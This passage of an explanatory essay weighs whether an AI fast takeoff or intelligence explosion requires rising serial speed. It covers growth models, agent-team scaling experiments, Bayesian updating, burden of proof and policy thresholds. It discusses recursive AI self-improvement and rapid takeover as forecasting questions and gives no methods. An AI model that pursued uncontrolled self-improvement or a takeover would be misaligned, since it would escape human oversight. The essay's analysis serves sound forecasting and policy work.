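| 1 month | 4× every time | About 17 million |

Gains as large as those in the third row probably can't continue for long, but the second row only requires the gain to double each time. The figures in the last two rows depend on a shorter generation bringing the same improvement as a longer one. If halving the generation time also reduces the gain from 4× to 2×, growth over the year is still 256-fold.

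Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the generation time, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't fall any further, and finally level off as AI runs out of room to improve. He thinks governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times. He also warns that nobody can tell from growth over a limited period whether it would ever become infinite, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability nobody has reached.

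In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. His paper still describes a steady tenfold speed-up as dangerous, because each year would bring a decade's worth of AI progress.

### More researchers or faster ones

Many slow researchers may achieve less than a few fast ones, even if both groups do the same amount of thinking. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts (the *stepping-on-toes effect*). If everyone works twice as fast and their experiments also run twice as fast, there is no extra duplication, and progress is exactly twice as fast.

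| λ | Speed of progress with 100 times as many researchers | Speed of progress if everything runs 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.75 | 32× | 100× |
| 1 | 100× | 100× |
| 1.4 | 631× | 100× |

The last row uses the λ from the 17-month calculation. This value implies that a company would gain more from doubling its staff than from making all its people and equipment twice as fast, which is hard to believe for very large workforces. Larger groups can be more productive per person, for example because people specialise. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reports increasing returns in research and development at the level of nations and mixed results for universities, but calls its findings preliminary. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of increasing the number of AI researchers from one million to two million.

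In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment about a slowed-down AI company. In a simple version, one company's staff work for a year. A second company has equally good staff but gives them only a week, with 52 times as many chips so that they can do the same total amount of computing. Most people would expect the second company to make much less progress, because its staff have no time to study one result before choosing the next experiment. If slowing staff down 52-fold reduces progress that much, speeding them up 52-fold should increase it a great deal.

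The argument is good evidence that researchers' thinking time matters, but it doesn't show that adding thinking time would help as much as removing it would hurt. Too little thinking time wastes a company's chips, but with plenty of it the company may run out of useful things to do while it waits for experiments. A week-long experiment seems to take a year to a researcher who thinks 52 times as fast.

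In the calculation by Davies and colleagues, the same chips could run either one fast stream of text or about 12,000 streams at a twenty-eighth of the speed. If running 28 times faster multiplies research output by 28, and running 12,000 streams multiplies it by 12,000^λ, the fast stream does more research only if λ is below about 0.35. Thousands of slow researchers would therefore still do more than one fast researcher under a moderate duplication penalty, though λ could fall that low in a very large workforce.

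### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested teams of up to 1,024 AI agents at Microsoft Research. The agents had six hours to write a program that behaved like an existing one, without internet access, and automatic tests scored the result. The teams had no manager, so each agent chose its own part of the work, messaged the others, and added its finished code to a shared version.

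| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of tests passed up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that. A team of 8 had passed 30% of the tests after 90 minutes, and a team of 128 reached that share in 30 minutes or less, so sixteen times as many agents made the work roughly three times as fast. Copying an existing program is probably easier to divide than research, because the agents can see from the start what each part should do.

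Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that very large teams of AI agents could do worse than smaller ones. They gave agents 12 hours to work on problems such as speeding up GPU code and proving theorems, and a program scored every attempt. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result counted, beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

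Running agents separately also has limits. In these experiments, 50 independent agents already achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N attempts is then expected to score roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

This approximation is somewhat too high for small N. More exactly, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Making ten thousand times as many attempts therefore only about doubles the benefit of picking the best one.

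Working in teams of ten raised the agents' average performance. On a task to write a formal proof of a theorem, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 55. Agents in a team shared their discoveries on a forum. Teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. Since Zhan and colleagues' teams of 1,024 still did better than smaller ones, the point where extra agents stop helping seems to depend on the task and on how the agents coordinate. That fits Trammell's idea of a ceiling that better tools can raise, although the two experiments also used different models.

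In a machine-learning task run by Wang and colleagues, an agent scored 52.0 on average after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. If the agent and its tools had both run twice as fast, it would have done 12 hours of work in 6, adding only 0.7 points to its 6-hour average. Adding a second agent instead raised the average by 5.4 points. This evidence comes from one task and a fairly small model, which seems to have run out of ideas early. A model better at research might gain more from the extra time.

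*AIRA_2* (2026) uses a formula to predict how well AI research agents will do with a given number of agents and amount of time:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The formula treats agents and time in the same way, and each doubling of either brings a smaller gain than the last. However, the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns built in, so a good fit doesn't show how quickly returns would diminish for a much larger workforce.

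### Trammell's proposed tests

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, for a fixed period. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on eight GPUs as quickly as possible. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also uses the speedrun to train an agent. In Trammell's test, researchers could see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether that size increases.

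A fixed period matters because progress can slow down either because too many agents are working at once or because they have already found the easy improvements. METR's NanoGPT experiment doesn't separate these causes, since its agents might have slowed down just as much working one at a time.

The nearest match to Trammell's test may be *AutoScientists* (2026), in which agents tried to improve the training of a small GPT model. Each experiment was a five-minute training run on one GPU. The agents formed three teams to work on the model's architecture, its training schedule and the method of updating its parameters. They found seven improvements in different parts of the program, and the paper credits their advantage over a single agent to exploring several directions at once. Trammell's test would also need to compare progressively larger teams to find where the advantage stops growing.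 The number of GPUs per agent should stay the same, or a shortage of chips could look like a coordination problem.

Trammell's paper also proposes taking the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT and adding each one by itself to the original program. If ten improvements all work alone, ten teams could have found them at the same time, but if each works only once the one before it has been added, people probably had to find them in sequence. This would measure how much of the work could have been done in parallel, even if nobody at the time would have thought of all ten ideas.

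Researchers would learn more from either test about coordination than about the length of experiments. Agents that get a result every five minutes can correct a bad plan almost at once, but a large team that waits three months for a training run may have to commit to many plans before learning whether the first one worked.

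## What would refute the claims, and who must show it

In the comment thread, the list's writer described what it would take to rule out a rapid takeover, which does require strong evidence. But rwallace had asked a slightly different question, which was what could count against the Singularity at all. On that question, rwallace was right that demanding proof that serial speed can never rise again would make the claim untestable. A stall in serial speed proves much less, but it can still make a fast takeoff less likely.

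### Evidence short of proof

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she left her keys in the kitchen. She searches most of the kitchen, which gives her an 80% chance of finding the keys if they are there, and doesn't find them. She hasn't proved that they are somewhere else. But she had only a 20% chance of finding nothing if the keys were in the kitchen, and a 100% chance if they weren't. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.2/1 = 0.2. By Bayes' theorem,

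new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

She started with odds of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 0.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 17%.

An observation supports a claim only if this ratio is above 1, so it isn't enough that the claim can explain the observation. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this test to a list of harmful chatbot behaviours, such as antisemitism, that two writers had offered as evidence of "alien drives" in AI. People behave in these ways too, so according to the essay the list fits human-like drives better.

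Before she searched, the woman had a 40% chance of finding the keys and a 60% chance of ending up at 17%. Weighted by these chances, the average of her possible later beliefs is her present belief:

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 16.7% = 50%

Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average, because she should then have changed them already. So if one result would raise her belief, the opposite result must lower it. Anyone who would have treated another decade of rapidly rising clock speeds as support for a fast takeoff therefore has to treat the stall in clock speeds as evidence against one.

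### The stall in an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose that before 2004 someone gave a 5% probability to a fast takeoff through rising chip speed, 15% to a fast takeoff by other routes, and 80% to no fast takeoff. Suppose also that a long stall in chip speed had a 10% probability in the first case and 50% in each of the other two.

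| | Before the stall | Probability of a stall | Product | After the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff through chip speed | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Fast takeoff by other routes | 15% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 16% |
| No fast takeoff | 80% | 0.5 | 0.400 | 83% |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Belief in a fast takeoff falls from 20% to about 17%. If clock speeds had kept rising, it would have gone up to about 23%.

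The effect is much larger for somebody who expected a takeoff only because of faster chips. If all 20% had rested on chip speed, belief would fall to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40) ≈ 5%

| Chip speed, before | Other routes, before | Fast takeoff, after the stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 15% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% |

The example also shows that proof of a deep physical limit might add little to the evidence from the stall. The stall had already lowered belief in a fast takeoff to 16.7%. Proof that serial speed could never rise again would reduce the probability of the chip-speed route to zero and lower belief in a fast takeoff to 15.8%, a further drop of less than one percentage point.

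XiXiDu, the third main participant in the thread, distrusted this use of numbers. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, identifies him as Alexander Kruel, who published interviews about the risks of AI from 2011 to 2013. Kruel could see how to apply probability theory to a game show with goats behind doors, but not to evidence such as a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought that putting numbers on such evidence only moved the guesswork from the conclusion to the evidence, and might make the result worse.

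The calculation shows which guesses matter, though it can't make them more accurate. If the probability of a stall in the chip-speed case is between 0.05 and 0.3 instead of 0.1, belief in a fast takeoff stays between 16% and 18%. Changing the starting split between the routes can move that belief between 5% and 20%. Two people who disagree about what the stall means should therefore compare how much they originally expected from chip speed.

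They should also count the stall only once. Someone who lowered their estimate in 2011 because of the slowdown can't lower it again in 2026 for the same reason. The slow growth since 2011 is new evidence, but anyone who already expected the stall to last should change their estimate only a little.

### When many routes make a claim hard to refute

Listing several routes to a takeoff is reasonable and doesn't dodge the evidence if each route could work. Someone who can get to work by train, bus or bicycle will probably arrive despite a rail strike.

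If ruling out one route to a fast takeoff never lowers the total probability, evidence against individual routes can't count against the claim. In the invented example, the stall takes about four percentage points from the chip-speed route. Anyone who still gives a fast takeoff 20% has moved those points to other routes, and should be able to say what they have learned about those routes that justifies the move. Adding a new route each time an old one fails has the same effect. A simple safeguard is to write down the routes and their probabilities before looking at the evidence.

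The routes may also share a premise. The LessWrong post *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* argues that the case for AI risk requires several things to be true at once. One is that AI can improve itself quickly. As an example of how slow discovery can be, the post cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which took almost four hundred years to prove.

More invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each of six routes has an independent 20% chance of working, but only if AI systems can do AI research as well as people, which has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one route works is

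0.3 × (1 − 0.8⁶) ≈ 22%

Ruling out one route lowers this probability only to 20%, but halving the probability of the shared premise lowers it to 11%. A sceptic therefore gains more by challenging a premise that every route needs than by ruling out the routes one at a time. Kruel challenged such a premise when he set hardware aside and asked for evidence that self-improvement would speed up discovery.

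### What would count against Claim A

Claim A says that a fast takeoff needs rising serial speed, so one fast takeoff without it would refute the claim. Other observations would make the claim less likely before any takeoff happens. In this table, r is the returns to research effort, and θ describes how quickly the limit on the number of useful researchers rises as software improves. The threshold for θ comes from the growth model, while the 90% and one-month figures are only suggestions.

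| Observation | Threshold | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A fast takeoff happens at constant serial speed | AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, while chips and models run no faster | AI companies and outside auditors |
| Many slow AI researchers do as well as fewer fast ones | Twice as many agents at half the speed make at least 90% as much progress | AI companies, METR |
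| AI research accelerates on fixed chips | The 90% interval for r is entirely above 1, with no growth in the number or speed of chips | Economists with companies' internal data |
| More researchers can work at once as software improves | θ is above 0.72, if r is 1.39 | Anyone who can run growing teams of AI agents |
| New generations of AI arrive sooner | The time between them falls from three months to one, on chips of the same speed | AI companies |

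Comparing slow and fast researchers is the most direct of these tests. A company would give a research problem to a group of AI agents running at normal speed. A second group, with twice as many agents running at half the speed, would get the same problem, deadline and chips for experiments. If the second group does nearly as well, serial speed matters little for that problem. If it makes only half as much progress, and adding more agents doesn't help, speed matters a great deal. The problems should include some where each experiment depends on the last, or the test will favour the larger group.

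Even a large advantage for the faster agents would show only that speed helps. It wouldn't establish Claim A, which requires AI systems at their present speed to be too slow for a takeoff lasting months.

AI has improved enormously since 2004 while clock speeds have barely risen, which is weak evidence against Claim A. It is weak because companies also bought far more chips over this period, models became faster at producing text, and none of this progress was a fast takeoff.

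### What would count against Claim B

Claim B is that a fast takeoff will happen. Without a deadline, no amount of waiting can refute it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely and leave that to future work. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a measurable version of the singularity in the comments under Harris's *Summary* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his version, the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, or more than about 26% a year on average. But this measures the effects of a takeoff, which might come years after the takeoff itself.

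A deadline could instead start on the day AI systems take over all AI research. In the slowest takeoff the growth model gave earlier, with r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, progress takes 40 months to double in speed. If its speed had not doubled by then, every version of the model that predicted acceleration would be wrong.

| Observation | Threshold | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation doesn't speed up progress much | Progress is less than twice as fast after 40 months | AI companies, Epoch AI |
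| Ideas get harder to find too quickly | The 90% interval for r is entirely below 1 | Economists with companies' internal data |
| A shortage of experiments holds research back | σ between labour and computing power is 0.5 or less, which caps progress at about twice its present speed | Economists with companies' internal data |
| Better models add little to research productivity | One point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds less than 7%, even for the newest models | AI companies, METR |
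| Each generation takes as long as the last and improves no more | Three months per generation, with constant or shrinking gains | AI companies |

The 7% is the lowest of the earlier thresholds for self-sustaining acceleration, and the surveys of productivity don't settle whether AI has reached it.

A low r or a low σ would count mainly against a software-driven intelligence explosion. A takeoff could still come from AI systems that design and build more chips, but it would probably be slower because chip factories take years to build.

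Dated forecasts provide another check. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If that doesn't happen, the forecast of an early start will have failed, but the failure would be weaker evidence against Claim B, because a late takeoff can still be fast.

Most of these measurements depend on data that only AI companies have. To estimate r, economists need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments, and the computing power that runs automated researchers. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports, including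 the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of algorithmic improvement.

Failing to find something is evidence against it only if somebody has looked properly. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn give the example of drug testing, where fifty tests that find no harmful effects are much better evidence that a drug is safe than one such test. Outsiders have had few chances to look for acceleration inside AI companies, so the absence of published proof is weak evidence that it is not happening.

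### Whether a fast takeoff needs unusually strong evidence

Some sceptics argue that people who predict an intelligence explosion must supply the evidence. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this case in a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, updated in January 2018. He was responding to I. J. Good's claim that such an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Felten's counterexample was chess. The ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like this, the speed of improvement might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence, I:

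dI/dt = k × ln I

When I rises from a thousand to a million, the speed of improvement only doubles, so growth is barely faster than a straight line. Felten said nobody could be sure that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible. He concluded that singularity theorists had to explain why machine design would work differently.

The chess result depends on the scale, which weakens the example. A player who is 100 points ahead on the Elo scale should score about 64%, or odds of 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a lead of 1,000 points gives odds of about 316 to 1. Linear growth in rating points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows whether research ability behaves more like the points or like the odds. Felten's argument is still a good answer to "unquestionably", but Claim B doesn't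 need that much certainty.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets a higher standard. He considers the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average person's. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. In his view, supporting it takes more than showing that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. By this standard, the list in the comment thread would do little to support a rapid takeover, even if sceptics could refute none of its items.

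Thorstad gives an explosion a low starting probability, partly because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad also finds the main arguments for an explosion weak. Chalmers, for example, compares Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately better machines. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), assumed that steady doublings in computing had required roughly constant effort. But according to economists Thorstad cites, chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace only by greatly increasing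 their effort.

Harris's post summarising Thorstad's paper drew two strong replies in the comments. Jaime Sevilla pointed out that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get much harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never treated diminishing returns as decisive, and that his paper was about technology, not the economy. RobertM asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of rapid self-improvement actually happening. rwallace had asked the other side the same question in 2011. It is just as fair to ask Thorstad, because demanding proof that no evidence could provide has the same fault as making an unfalsifiable claim.

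A confident estimate of r above 1 on a fixed stock of chips would be a good answer to RobertM. The existing estimates are relevant to Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns, but they are too uncertain to settle it.

How much evidence a claim needs depends on its starting probability. Raising a claim's probability from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is 4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from 1%, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely, and from 0.1%, 999 times. Calling a claim extraordinary is therefore of little use without a rough estimate of its starting probability.

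Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tried to do this for the related claim that AI able to automate essentially all the work behind scientific and technological progress will arrive this century. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that produced most of the analyses he used. He thought that people who call such a forecast too wild usually have in mind a simple view that makes it seem unlikely. Each of these views gives a starting probability, which he compared with his own estimate. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that the remaining evidence would need to close the gap.

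| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the most important century | About 0.1% | 15–30% | About 180–430 |
| Such AI arrives by 2036 | 8% | Over 10% | Over 1.3 |
| Such AI arrives by 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 |
| Such AI arrives by 2100 | 20% | About 67% | About 8 |

The starting probabilities for arrival dates are based only on how long people have tried to build such AI, how much they have invested, and their lack of success by 2021. Serious attempts began around 1956, so the coming decades will account for a large share of the total effort. Failure so far is therefore only weak evidence of failure later.

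Karnofsky concluded that the burden of proof wasn't enormous, and likelihood ratios of 7 or 8 support that conclusion for the arrival of such AI. He also said that two centuries of economic growth at a few per cent a year made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated, and projecting that trend leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warned against relying much on this projection. The right default is therefore unclear even for somebody who expects the past to continue, because it depends on which period they choose.

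However, Karnofsky's starting probabilities are about when such AI arrives, and a takeoff would come after that. If such AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 20% chance of then setting off a fast takeoff, the probability of both is 10%. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow, so he and Karnofsky could both be right.

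### Conjectures with high stakes

Kruel had complained that unsupported conjectures win out when their stakes are high enough. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems to justify paying. Another commenter on the same LessWrong post joked that anyone who refuses to pay will receive twice as much good as the stranger threatened harm. Both claims are easy to make up, and without evidence for either, the man has no reason to act on one instead of the other. This supports Kruel's demand that people with a conjecture provide some evidence for it.

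A comment under the LessWrong post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* answers this kind of objection. The commenter didn't accept a sharp line between evidence and plausible reasoning, and advised anyone who doubts that AI would improve itself to give that step a low probability, perhaps 5%, instead of objecting to arguments under uncertainty in general. This is good advice, but people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 5%, so a sceptic who settles on that figure may still have good reason to prepare.

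### Believing and acting

Hahn and Oaksford argued in a 2007 paper that the burden of proof comes from law, where a court has to reach a decision. People discussing what is true can keep talking without reaching one, even if each only moves from 20% to 17%. A burden of proof becomes necessary when somebody has to choose what to do, and its weight should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts because convicting an innocent person is especially bad.

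Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, also held that the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the discussion. One of his examples was gun safety, where people should treat a gun as loaded until they have checked it. A man may be 99% sure that his gun is empty and still be right not to point it at anyone. Checking is easy and a mistake could kill somebody, so he needs very little evidence of danger to justify being careful.

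For decisions about a takeoff, a simple version of the rule is to act if

probability of a fast takeoff × loss the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of losses if a fast takeoff happened. It is worthwhile if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 10%. In the earlier example, someone who attributed only 5 of the original 20 percentage points to chip speed would still be at 17% after the stall and should support the measure, but someone who attributed all 20 to it would be down to 5% and should not. A reporting rule that costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of losses in a fast takeoff is worthwhile above 2%, so both should support it.

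Governments rarely have such clear numbers. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late for them to prepare.

Because the stakes are high, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and mixed, but they expect one to move faster than normal policymaking, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Governments could tie each measure to a threshold like the ones above, so that a confident estimate of r above 1, for example, would trigger stricter oversight.

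Early action can also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours, and that delays would postpone the benefits of AI. Thorstad adds a reason to wait if powerful AI is further away than its forecasters think. Later generations will know more and will probably be richer, and safety methods for today's systems may not work on future ones, just as methods for older rule-based programs may be of little use for neural networks. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to spending heavily now on safeguards for one particular kind of AI. It is a much weaker objection to collecting data on how quickly AI research is speeding up, because governments need that data to judge whether they can safely wait.
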